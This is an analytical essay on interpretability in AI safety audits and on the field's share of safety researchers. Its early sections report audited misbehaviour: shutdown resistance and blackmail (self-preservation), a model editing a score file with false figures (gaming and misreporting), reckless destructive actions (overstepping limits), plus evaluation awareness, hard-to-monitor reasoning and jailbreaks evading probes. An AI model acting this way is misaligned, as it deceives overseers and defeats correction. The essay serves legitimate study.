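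Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 despite the findings, having concluded that it was very likely among the most trustworthy systems yet released. The safeguards it had prepared for the release were based on the model's dangerous capabilities. The steering experiment affected how much people could trust the alignment tests, but nobody outside the company could repeat it without the model's weights.

### Later release audits

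At the end of its work on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic recommended that every developer of leading models make white-box audits, which examine a model's internals, a standard part of testing before release. Anthropic has largely done this with its own models.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 used an SAE about two thirds of the way through the model. hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic's researchers used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each feature would alter the output, which let them find the features that mattered to a particular action and not just those that were active. Segerie's caution about a feature labelled "deception" applies to these labels too.

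Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after that audit appeared. Fewer than 1% of the transcripts in its basic behavioural audit mentioned evaluation, according to the technology site allthings.how, so the transcripts alone gave little reason for concern. But when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness, deceptive behaviour rose by more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic said the finding needed further work and released the model without fully resolving it.

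Of the published audits, this one most clearly revealed a problem in the model's internals that its outputs had not shown. It also illustrates a weakness of auditing that critics pointed to from the start, which is that a warning prevents nothing unless the developer acts on it. Anthropic may have been right to go ahead, because deception could still be rare even after a larger rise than before, and the second-hand account gives no rates. The company also had Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment. The review pointed to time pressure and open questions about evaluation awareness, but a model from the same developer is hardly an independent check.

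In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Behavioural tests alone could find the actions, but the internal evidence is also evidence about their cause, which affects the choice of remedy. Clearer instructions might help a model that has misunderstood the rules but do little for one that breaks them knowingly. However, evidence that a model represents an action as forbidden does not by itself show that it decided to do it anyway.

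Interpretability has an established but modest place in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. The white-box analyses take up about five pages under the heading "Reliability of this assessment", next to a check for deliberate underperformance. The equivalent part of the Sonnet 4.5 card ran to 26 pages. Page counts are a poor measure of effort, but the placement suggests that the analyses are meant to help Anthropic judge how far to trust its behavioural tests, which remain the main evidence.

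Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has a similar section. It also raises the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to recent disclosures about its models' behavior during cybersecurity evaluations, and it still released the models. The company found Mythos 5.1 unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which it takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

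Anthropic runs most of these evaluations itself. It names outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute for Opus 5, but readers mostly have to judge the white-box work from the company's own description. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reads the cards, agreed with the decision to release that model but thought the process behind such decisions was breaking down. He did not expect it to reach the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

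Other leading developers have published less work of this kind. The evidence about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra described earlier came from the model's behaviour and its chain of thought. Google's best-documented use of model internals is in a product already running.

### The global workspace paper

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a way to read a model's activations that might seem well suited to audits. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to use that word later. Researchers can then list the words that are active inside the model, whether or not it writes them.

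The words active inside a model can affect its answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes a model completing a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" becomes active partway through, though it appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

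Researchers returned to a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. Patterns representing the words "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, which it otherwise never did. This agrees with the earlier steering results, which relied on a different way of finding the patterns. The confirmation is only partly independent, because the same company studied the same model and the concern about side effects applies here too.

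Another example comes from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false figures. Anthropic interprets "realistic" as a likely sign that the model was trying to make the figures look plausible. An auditor could have found the edit itself by checking the file, so the lens adds evidence about intent.

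Anthropic does not say whether anyone used the lens during the Opus 4.6 audit, and it does not say that the lens's readings influenced the release. The paper shows that the method can provide information about material from an audit, but not that it improves an audit.

The lens may also cover too little of the model's activity for some purposes. The patterns it finds hold only a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Without them, the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts from a passage, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. The lens is therefore a promising way to detect a deceptive plan that a model has to reason its way to, but a habit of giving misleading answers, learned through long training, might bypass these patterns altogether.

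Outsiders can check at least some of this. Anthropic released its code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic also invited comments from several experts and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The experts included Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the work. Neither the reproduction nor the commentary can confirm the findings about Claude's behaviour in the blackmail and score-file scenarios, because that requires access to Claude.

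### Finding out why a model misbehaved

The score-file example raises the question of why the model did it, which Shah wanted interpretability to help answer after serious incidents. Nanda imagines catching a model putting a serious security flaw into code that monitors other systems. The model might be sabotaging the monitor or just confused. He doubts that anyone would respond properly without a rigorous case for what happened and why, and thinks interpretability researchers are well placed to make that case.

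His team at Google DeepMind studied a case of this type, in which models appeared to resist being shut down. A model working through a list of tasks might disable a script that would switch it off, either to preserve itself or because it took finishing the list as its most important instruction. Telling the model that shutdown comes first should end the resistance if it has misjudged its priorities, but is less likely to help if it is trying to survive.

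One test of whether researchers understand a behaviour is whether they can find a small change to the prompt that stops it. Google DeepMind illustrates this test with its shutdown work, but the test needs only prompts and outputs. Researchers used the same kind of evidence to trace Gemma's coding mistake to the names "max" and "min", in a study where tools that read activations did not improve predictions.

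Such cases support employing people trained in interpretability more than they support using interpretability tools. The Google team more or less accepts this. It counts the habit of forming and testing rival explanations among the strengths its members bring to safety, but says that the habit is hardly unique to them and that its programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability.

### Probes in live products

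Google's use of probes in Gemini is easier to assess because the job is well defined and the alternatives are known. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting users who ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. A second language model could read every prompt instead, but one as capable as the first could double the cost of running the service. A probe adds almost no cost because it uses activations that the first model has already computed.

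The researchers first had to make probes work on long prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of around a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an ordinary linear probe averages its score over all of them. If 100 tokens of an attack score +10 each and the other 999,900 score −1, the average is about −0.999 and the probe misses the attack. A probe could use the single highest score instead, but a very long prompt gives it many chances of a false alarm. One such probe flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average of the scores for ten tokens at a time, then uses the highest of these averages.

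| Classifier | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Disguised attacks missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reading the text | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
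| Ordinary linear probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

The overall figure includes some tests that are not in the table, and it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By this measure, the selected probe came fairly close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, it missed about twice as many attacks as Flash when another model had disguised them inside a story.

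The best system used both. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones on:

- below a lower threshold, allow the prompt
- above an upper threshold, flag it
- in between, ask the language model

When the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, the two together made fewer errors than either alone. Kramár and colleagues report that such a pair can outperform Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost, though the uncertainty ranges for most settings overlap.

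This is the clearest practical success for reading a model's internals. It also answers part of Segerie's argument that simpler methods would do the same job, since that argument depends on black-box methods costing no more. The text classifier could find most of what the probe found, so the probe's main advantage is its lower cost, which makes a company more likely to check every prompt. This success took a more complex probe than the ordinary linear one, which did well on short harmful requests in the earlier comparisons but missed nearly every attack in a long prompt.

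However, the probe doesn't explain how Gemini works, and it looks for bad intentions in users. Cybersecurity experts could label examples of attacks to train it, but nobody has a comparable supply of confirmed cases in which a model deceived its developers. Its success is therefore only weak evidence that a probe could detect deception by a model.

Google tested the probes itself, partly on real traffic with personal details removed, and says the findings informed the version it deployed. The error rates were measured on those test sets, so they do not show how many attacks the live system stops. Every method in the comparison missed some attacks that used published jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

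## How many safety researchers work on interpretability

Google's probes are a practical use of interpretability, but critics also say that the field takes too many of the people who could be working on AI safety. Their criticism depends partly on how many people work on interpretability, which one can check without deciding how many should.

### The 2023 evidence about beginners

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie reported that in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an AI safety training course, were on interpretability. Students at three recent ML4Good bootcamps, which introduce people to AI safety, had all started out interested in interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. Interpretability places at MATS were among the most competitive.

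The ARENA figure is strong evidence of what people on that course wanted to do. But it covers only one session, and a final project doesn't commit anyone to a career.

The hackathon figure compares attendance per event, so it doesn't give interpretability's share of all participants. If half of Apart's hackathons had been on interpretability, they would have drawn about 76% of the participants; if a quarter had been, about 51%. Many people also return to their usual work after a hackathon.

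Competition for places measures demand, which can be high in an area that employs few people. Suppose that 50 people apply for two interpretability places and 20 apply for four places in another area. Interpretability is far more competitive, but the other area trains twice as many researchers. Segerie's worry about MATS was partly that people tried hard to get in, were turned down and lost motivation. That is a real harm, but those people do not add to the number working on interpretability.

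Segerie said he was "a bit less confident" that interpretability was over-represented among senior researchers. Redwood Research and the AI company Conjecture had partly moved away from interpretability, while Apollo Research, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had active new teams and Anthropic still had a team. He gave no team sizes. Ngo's view that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability rested on Segerie's figures, so it is not independent evidence.

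### New researchers at MATS

MATS provides better evidence than ARENA because it is larger and has released figures for several cohorts. In summer 2023, when the ARENA course ran, MATS had 60 scholars. About a fifth of their final projects involved mechanistic interpretability, and about a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do. Interpretability was popular at MATS but did not dominate it as it did ARENA.

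The next MATS cohort, in winter 2023-24, had 63 scholars. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 52% of presentations featured interpretability research. By the scholars' research agendas, interpretability's share was 44%, compared with 18% for evaluations and demonstrations and 17% for oversight and control.

Some of the jump from a fifth to a half probably comes from differing definitions. The summer figure covers only mechanistic interpretability, while the winter one covers interpretability of any kind, and a presentation can feature interpretability without being mainly about it. In the winter, 16 of the mentors were also new. MATS selects mentors first and lets them choose scholars to suit their projects, so what a cohort studies depends on which mentors MATS picks as well as on what newcomers want to study.

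Rocket and colleagues evidently thought the share had grown too large. They planned to move MATS away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and to support mentors in AI governance. They also noted that MATS had about 60 scholars in a field of about 500 technical researchers, so taking too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally change the make-up of the field. In summer 2024, MATS had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors, at least four of them in governance.

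By MATS's summer 2026 cohort, evaluations and control each had more places to apply for than interpretability did. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, MATS's unsigned analysis of that cohort's applications, sorts by subject most of the streams (sets of places under a particular mentor or team) open to applicants for empirical research. Each stream ranked the applicants it wanted, and offers went to those near the top.

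| Area | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream | Applicants ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 6.8% |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 699 | 64 | 8.6% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 9.4% |

People could apply in more than one area, so the three groups of applicants overlap heavily. Interpretability was still the hardest of the three to get into, which fits what Segerie said in 2023, but the gap was modest and chance could explain part of it. Evaluations drew more applicants in total. None of these differences was close to the threefold difference in attendance at Apart's hackathons, although the other two areas probably benefited from having more streams.

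The analysis leaves out Nanda's stream because he runs his own selection process. He is one of the best-known mentors in the field, so the table probably understates both the demand for interpretability and the number of places. Interpretability made up 8 of the 34 streams covered (24%), or 9 of 35 (26%) with Nanda's included. Interpretability's share of the whole programme may be smaller, because MATS also had tracks in policy, technical governance and theory.

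The MATS programme as a whole has become much harder to enter. It accepted 15% of its 429 applicants in winter 2023–24. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers, or roughly 5%. The disappointment Segerie described among applicants to interpretability streams is now common in every area.

### Paid staff in 2025

Hackathons and training cohorts don't show where established researchers work. The most detailed count of those researchers here is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists organisations with their founding dates, subject areas and estimated staff in full-time equivalents. In September 2025 it listed 67 active technical organisations with 604 staff.

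Ten of those organisations carry the label "interpretability", and their estimated staff add up to 122, or 20% of the total.

| Organisation | Estimated staff |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 |
| David Bau's research group | 12 |
| Timaeus | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's research group | 5 |
| Tilde | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 4 |
| Simplex | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2 |

Only a miscellaneous category, with 190 staff, is larger than interpretability. Organisations that mainly evaluate models have 100 staff, and those labelled "LLM safety" (large language model safety) have 82. AI control has 11, and monitoring models' written reasoning, which Segerie preferred to interpretability, has four.

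Those last two figures are too low to take literally because the count gives each organisation only one label, which also affects the figure for interpretability. OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning, for example, but all 15 of its listed staff count under LLM safety. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company also has an Alignment Science team. Google DeepMind's 30 people all fall in the miscellaneous category, even though the count is meant to include its mechanistic interpretability team.

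The staff numbers are rough too. The analyst looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the analyst's estimates for past years kept rising as more organisations were found, and estimated that the current total might be too low by 50–100%. An undercount would leave interpretability's share unchanged if it were proportional across research areas, but nobody knows whether it is.

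Trainees add little to the total. MATS had 98 fellows in summer 2025 for a ten-week research phase, equivalent to about 19 people working for a year. Even if all of them had worked on interpretability, counting them would raise its share from 20% to about 23%. A larger share among beginners matters more for who will be working in the field in five years.

### How the share changes with the definition

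The list gives a figure for each organisation, so we can see how much the answer depends on the labels. The table below shows the results of changing one or two assumptions at a time. None of the alternatives is a proper estimate, and several are deliberately extreme.

| Who counts as an interpretability researcher | Interpretability staff | Total staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the ten labelled organisations | 122 | 604 | 20% |
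| The same, but nobody at Anthropic | 82 | 604 | 14% |
| The ten organisations, plus everyone listed at Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 167 | 604 | 28% |
| All of these, plus everyone at three groups that have worked on probes or steering | 206 | 604 | 34% |
| The ten organisations, as a share of technical and non-technical safety staff | 122 | 1,104 | 11% |

The second and third rows show how much giving each organisation a single label could distort the figure, at least for the three large developers. The true figure must be above 14%, since Anthropic clearly has interpretability researchers, and below 28%, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI clearly have people doing other things. Both limits depend on the staff estimates being about right.

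The fourth row adds FAR.AI, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety in an attempt to include people who study a model's internals without reverse-engineering it. FAR.AI has written about white-box tools for detecting deception, Apollo has tested probes, and Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has argued for representation engineering. Most of the 39 people at these organisations probably spend most of their time on other work, so 34% is far too high an estimate. A few people elsewhere may use probes or steering vectors, but there would have to be many of them for the true share to reach a third.

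A narrower definition of interpretability would lower the share. Many critics object only to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer models, and some staff at the ten labelled organisations presumably use simpler tools such as linear probes. The list doesn't show which staff these are, and these critics cannot count them as misused talent.

The last row of the table also counts the roughly 500 people who work on policy, governance and advocacy. Segerie thought more of the field's effort should go to governance, so this wider total may be more relevant for his purposes. About one in nine of the people in it works at an organisation with the interpretability label.

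University researchers are harder to count. The academic groups on the list have about 130 staff, of whom 17, or 13%, are in the two interpretability groups. Including these academics slightly lowers the overall share working on interpretability. But the list probably omits many academics who study the internals of models without belonging to a group known for AI safety.

Nanda gave a broader figure in July 2025, when he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability had grown fairly recently to "a couple of hundred people". Taking that to mean 200 adds 78 people to both the interpretability count and the total, which raises interpretability's share to about 29%. This calculation leaves the counts for other areas unchanged. If each of those areas were actually 50% larger than its count, interpretability's share would be about 22%.

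Counting more academics therefore raises interpretability's share only if the list has missed proportionally more of them in interpretability than in other areas. It may well have, because a paper on how a network represents concepts interests people who aren't concerned about catastrophic risk. But that would also weaken the complaint about talent, because interpretability hasn't drawn an academic away from other safety work if they would otherwise have studied some other property of neural networks.

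### Whether the share has risen since 2023

The available figures come from different groups of people and use different definitions, so they don't form a single trend.

| Date | Population | What counts as interpretability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 16 final projects at ARENA | Projects Segerie described as interpretability | 88% |
| Summer 2023 | Final projects by MATS scholars | Mechanistic interpretability only | About 20% |
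| Winter 2023–24 | Presentations by MATS scholars | Any presentation featuring interpretability | 52% |
| Winter 2023–24 | MATS scholars | Scholars with an interpretability research agenda | 44% |
| September 2025 | 604 technical safety staff | Everyone at an organisation labelled interpretability | 20% |
| Summer 2026 | 34 MATS streams for empirical research | Streams grouped under interpretability, without Nanda's | 24% |

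The share of new MATS researchers working on interpretability has probably fallen since the winter of 2023–24. The 2026 figure counts streams instead of people, but the applicants those streams ranked were divided similarly. Interpretability would be back at 44% only if Nanda's stream had an unusually large number of scholars. Nanda told Wiblin that he takes about eight per cohort, and MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026. The fall matches what MATS said it wanted to do, so it is weak evidence that newcomers themselves have lost interest.

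It is less clear whether the share has fallen since summer 2023. The share recorded then, a fifth of projects, might have been closer to the later figures if it had included probing, steering and other concept-based work. The ARENA result can't settle this, because a course and a mentorship programme attract people at different stages. A later ARENA session whose projects were classified in the same way would be a much fairer comparison.

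Organisations' founding dates suggest that interpretability's share of paid safety staff has risen. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* applies each organisation's 2025 staff estimate to every year since it was founded, so the figures show which areas gained new organisations but not how existing teams grew. On this basis, interpretability's share was 15% in 2022, 12% in 2023 and 20% in 2025.

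The dip in 2023 came from growth in evaluations. The list dates METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute to that year, and they now have 100 staff between them. In 2024 the growth was mostly in interpretability. The 15 organisations listed as founded that year had 83 staff in 2025, 57 of them at six interpretability organisations. Goodfire and Transluce account for 44 of those 57. In a field this small, a couple of successful new organisations can therefore move the share by several percentage points.

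This method probably exaggerates the rise because it uses a constant number of safety staff for Google DeepMind since 2010 and a constant 40 safety researchers for Anthropic since 2021. If the large developers expanded their other safety teams faster than their interpretability teams after 2023, the share could have stayed level or fallen.

There is much less doubt that the absolute number of interpretability researchers has risen. The same analyst estimated that about 300 people worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, so an area that kept its share would have doubled. Wiblin says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Someone who thinks interpretability needs only a few dozen people has more reason to object now than Segerie had in 2023, even if its share of safety researchers hasn't changed.

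Nanda expected mechanistic interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed" compared with other areas of safety, though he still wanted more talented people to enter it. His opinion carries some weight because he supervises newcomers and leads a team that hires them, but he was judging where the next person should go and did not base this on a count. Trainees also take time to become staff. Many who chose interpretability at MATS in the winter of 2023–24 would have been looking for permanent jobs by 2025, so interpretability's smaller share of streams in 2026 may not affect the paid workforce for another year or two.

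## Why newcomers choose interpretability and whether that is a misallocation

Critics believe that newcomers choose interpretability because it is accessible and enjoyable, and conclude that AI safety is wasting some of its talent. There is little evidence about newcomers' motives, and headcounts don't show why people chose the field. A few people have described their own reasons, and some teachers and mentors have reported what they saw newcomers do, but much of the other commentary on motives is conjecture.

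### What attracts people

When Filan asked Nanda in early 2023 why he worked on mechanistic interpretability, Nanda first said that "it's just really fun" and that this mattered quite a lot to him. He then gave his safety reasons and added that he found the subject scientifically fascinating. In July 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that he found the problems very pretty and was motivated by short feedback loops, which let a researcher quickly find out whether an idea was right.

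Segerie writes in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that he was wondering how to reuse his background in mathematics and machine learning, and went into interpretability without asking many questions. He says he later steered too many of his own students towards it and is trying to correct this. He found that interpretability was a "very powerful attractor" at his bootcamps. He still uses it in his classes because it engages people, but he already has enough material for ten hours of teaching and sees no need for more.

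Someone who had supported teams at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, noticed the same attraction. In a comment on an article in the newsletter Transformer, they recalled an upsurge of mechanistic interpretability teams there in 2021. They thought the research was cool at the time but now say that it "nerdsniped many", meaning that it absorbed people so much that they neglected everything else. Nanda used the same term when he told 80,000 Hours why he expected the field to attract too many people compared with other areas of safety.

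Interpretability is also unusually easy to start. According to Nanda, a beginner can teach herself the basics with free online computing, and needs few concepts to follow the latest papers. She should be able to reason fluently about matrices and basic probability, but doesn't need a mathematics degree. Nanda had supervised about 50 people through MATS, and found that a weekly meeting with a mentor was often enough for people new to research to produce papers for top conferences within three or four months. This is one mentor's experience with people he had selected, so a typical beginner might take longer.

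Nanda thinks interpretability has better teaching materials than newer areas such as AI control, and he sends beginners to tutorials from the ARENA course. Nearly all of the course's final projects in June 2023 were on interpretability. This may partly reflect what the course taught, since students who have just spent weeks practising one kind of research will probably choose it for a project.

Early entrants had another incentive. In a different interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he joined when the field was tiny but exciting. He said people who enter a fast-growing field can very quickly become some of its most experienced members, and that this has little to do with how good they are. With hundreds of people now in the field, a newcomer in 2026 can't expect to rise as fast.

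An old distinction in AI separates "neats", who want systems with clear and orderly principles, from "scruffies", who accept messy systems that work. Early neural network researchers counted as scruffies. Hendrycks and Hiscott conjecture that mechanistic interpretability attracts neats, who would like deep learning to be tidier than it is. Nanda partly fits this description. One of his early inspirations was finding that a small network did a type of arithmetic with an unexpectedly beautiful algorithm, and he hoped researchers might come to understand everything important in a model. By 2025 he had given up that hope and compared interpretability to biology, which lacks the elegant laws of physics, but he stayed in the field.

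Ngo suggested a simpler reason in the comments on Segerie's post. He thought so many people worked on interpretability mainly because they didn't see alternatives that looked as promising. If he is right, complaining that interpretability is fashionable won't change much, and critics would do better to make a detailed case for other research. His explanation is also conjecture, but it is easier to test than a theory about taste, because one could show newcomers a good account of the alternatives and see whether their choices change.

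### The streetlight argument

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares most AI safety researchers to the drunk man in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks these researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones that could determine whether humanity survives.

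He attributes this mainly to selection. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months to do research. Alice works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. She learns why this is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their claims. He gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him. Everyone can see that he is making progress on something, even though it is hard to measure whether his work makes humanity safer.

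Most researchers in a field can end up working on easy problems even if newcomers don't prefer them. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. After six months, 10 of those working on hard problems have results, compared with 60 of those on easy ones. If only people with results continue, 60 of the remaining 70, or 86%, will be working on easy problems.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, which he admits is speculation. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors, doesn't see how to begin, and turns back to an easier problem. Afterwards she justifies the choice, for example on the grounds that work on the easier problem will make useful marginal progress.

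None of these characters works on interpretability. Wentworth's complaint covers most of AI safety, and he assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems, linking to arguments made elsewhere. He also concedes that his selection model would produce the same result if the easy problems happened to be the right ones. His essay therefore explains how a field could go wrong but doesn't show that interpretability has. Segerie comes closer to a specific example when he says that researchers chose to study induction heads because they were easy to study.

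Ngo regards quick feedback as a sign of a promising science, while on Wentworth's account it can keep people working on the wrong problem. Researchers may soon learn from an experiment whether they have correctly described a circuit, but not whether the description will help prevent a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme tries to reduce this gap by measuring progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the safety problems researchers want to solve. The streetlight argument weakens as the tasks more closely resemble those problems.

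Wentworth's proposed remedy also makes his essay hard to use as an argument for redirecting newcomers. He blames recruitment through the university clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The clubs bring in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who he thinks mostly lack the skills to make headway on the hardest problems. In his view, those problems take someone at roughly the level of a postdoctoral physicist. If he is right, an ordinary newcomer who left interpretability for one of them would probably end up like Alice. Wentworth would rather recruit different people, and thinks they should form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

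### What AI companies gain

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a short 2024 essay, suggests that the interests of the companies funding interpretability may help explain why newcomers choose it. The essay compares the field to the space race, which took up 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. It attributes that spending to the military value of the technology, since landing a rocket on a particular part of the Moon takes very similar technology to landing one on a Soviet city. In AI safety, companies may likewise support interpretability because understanding their models' internals can help them find inefficiencies and build better products, while the researchers enjoy a more inspiring story about saving the world.

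This is conjecture about why companies spend money. The essay quotes the developers of one new model design, who said tests from mechanistic interpretability had informed their work. The quotation shows that developers can benefit from interpretability, but not that companies fund it for this reason. The essay also describes alignment as increasingly "dominated" by interpretability and work on making models obedient. This was probably an exaggeration as a description of paid staff, since interpretability organisations employed only about a fifth of them in 2025.

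In a later review, the author mostly stood by the essay but acknowledged that commenters had suggested other explanations. One was that interpretability prepares people for ordinary machine learning jobs. Another was that AI companies find interpretability work easy to evaluate because it draws on skills they already have. Both could influence newcomers without any company planning it. Someone who isn't sure of finding a job in safety has good reason to choose research that other employers will also value.

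Interpretability research could be useful even if commercial interests explained its funding. Those interests would be a reason to examine a company's claims carefully, but people would still have to judge the work by its results.

### Three claims that people run together

Critics often move from the motives of newcomers to advice about what they should do. The argument contains three claims:

- People choose interpretability because it appeals to them.
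- Interpretability takes too large a share of safety researchers.
- The next newcomer should do something else.

The evidence about motives supports only the claim about interpretability's appeal, and we can't infer from it how many interpretability researchers there should be. Many people become doctors partly for the salary and status, yet a country can still have too few doctors. Strong demand also doesn't always produce a large field. In summer 2026, interpretability was harder to get into at MATS than evaluations or control, but it had fewer streams than either.

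Even if too large a share of newcomers choose interpretability, it may still be the right choice for a particular newcomer. Suppose the average newcomer would contribute twice as much in AI control as in interpretability. Someone with an exceptional talent for interpretability and little for control might still contribute more in interpretability, and so might someone whom no control researcher has time to supervise. Conversely, a gifted policy analyst should probably work on policy even if interpretability has too few people.

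People in the debate hold different combinations of these views. Ngo defended the field but thought junior researchers probably gave it too much weight. Hendrycks and Hiscott want to reduce the resources for mechanistic interpretability because they find its results disappointing, a reason that would apply whatever attracts people to the field. Wiblin, summarizing the July 2025 interview, calls mechanistic interpretability "probably too popular relative to other alignment research" but adds that the field still needs people.

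Nanda said in that interview that he wanted a much larger part of the AI field to work on safety, including interpretability. Someone who expects the number of safety researchers to grow can want more of them to work on interpretability, but also want them to be a smaller share of the total. Nanda also thought too many interpretability researchers were pursuing near-complete understanding, though he didn't want that number to fall to zero.

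### Recruitment, skills and personal fit

Some researchers might never have entered AI safety if interpretability hadn't attracted them. Segerie accepts that it is very good at recruiting technical people, and compares it to a "honeypot". He thinks most of them should then move to something else, unless interpretability is their strong comparative advantage. This would require recruits to be willing to leave the subject that attracted them. He says interpretability can displace especially valuable work by researchers at big AI companies, whose positions may give them unusually good alternatives.

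Some people do move to other areas of safety. Cody Rushing, whom Nanda supervised at MATS, now works full time on AI control at Redwood Research. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he was pleased with this, and that people who work on control also value the ability to do good experiments. He suggested someone struggling to get into any area of safety might benefit from learning some interpretability, because it teaches technical skills and is easy to practise outside an established team.

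Rushing's move shows that the skills can transfer, but it doesn't show how often people use them elsewhere in safety. The same skills also make it easier to leave safety for an ordinary machine learning job. Judging the value of interpretability as training would require knowing where former trainees work several years later.

Defenders also point out that people tend to work better on problems they enjoy. The researcher Daniel Tan's experience suggests this is true, and shows that interpretability doesn't appeal to every capable newcomer. He spent six months on mechanistic interpretability and didn't get very far, although he considered himself reasonably competent. He mentions a lack of good mentors, poor time management and mediocre research judgement, but thinks the biggest problem was motivation. He doesn't like working on fundamental methods, which felt too disconnected from the broader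 questions he cares about.

Nanda thinks people in AI safety assume too readily that a researcher could do equally good work in any area. He expects he would be much less effective in another one, even leaving aside his accumulated knowledge. Wiblin found it hard to believe that someone could be extremely well suited to interpretability but not to control or to supervising advanced AI systems, especially at 19 or 20. Nanda replied that he had no data from randomised trials, but his impression was that the best junior researchers were far better than the merely good ones, and that whether they would excel elsewhere depended on their strengths. He thought a driven and flexible person could probably succeed in most areas, while someone who loves quick experiments might find ordinary machine learning much less motivating.

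This is a good argument for letting exceptional people follow their interests, but a weaker one for the average newcomer. Nanda himself told 80,000 Hours that people who feel fairly indifferent between areas should probably choose a more neglected one.

### A simple model of opportunity cost

A simple model shows how much depends on what recruits would otherwise have done. Suppose that each entrant contributes v to safety through interpretability. A share r of them would otherwise have done alternative safety work worth a each, and the rest would have contributed nothing. With N entrants, AI safety gains Nv from their interpretability work and loses Nra from the work they would have done instead. It therefore gains overall when

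v > r × a

In this hypothetical example, there are 100 entrants and interpretability is half as valuable as the alternative (v = 5 and a = 10, in arbitrary units).

| Share who would otherwise do other safety work (r) | Value of v needed to break even | Gained from interpretability | Lost from other safety work | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 500 | 300 | +200 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 500 | 900 | −400 |

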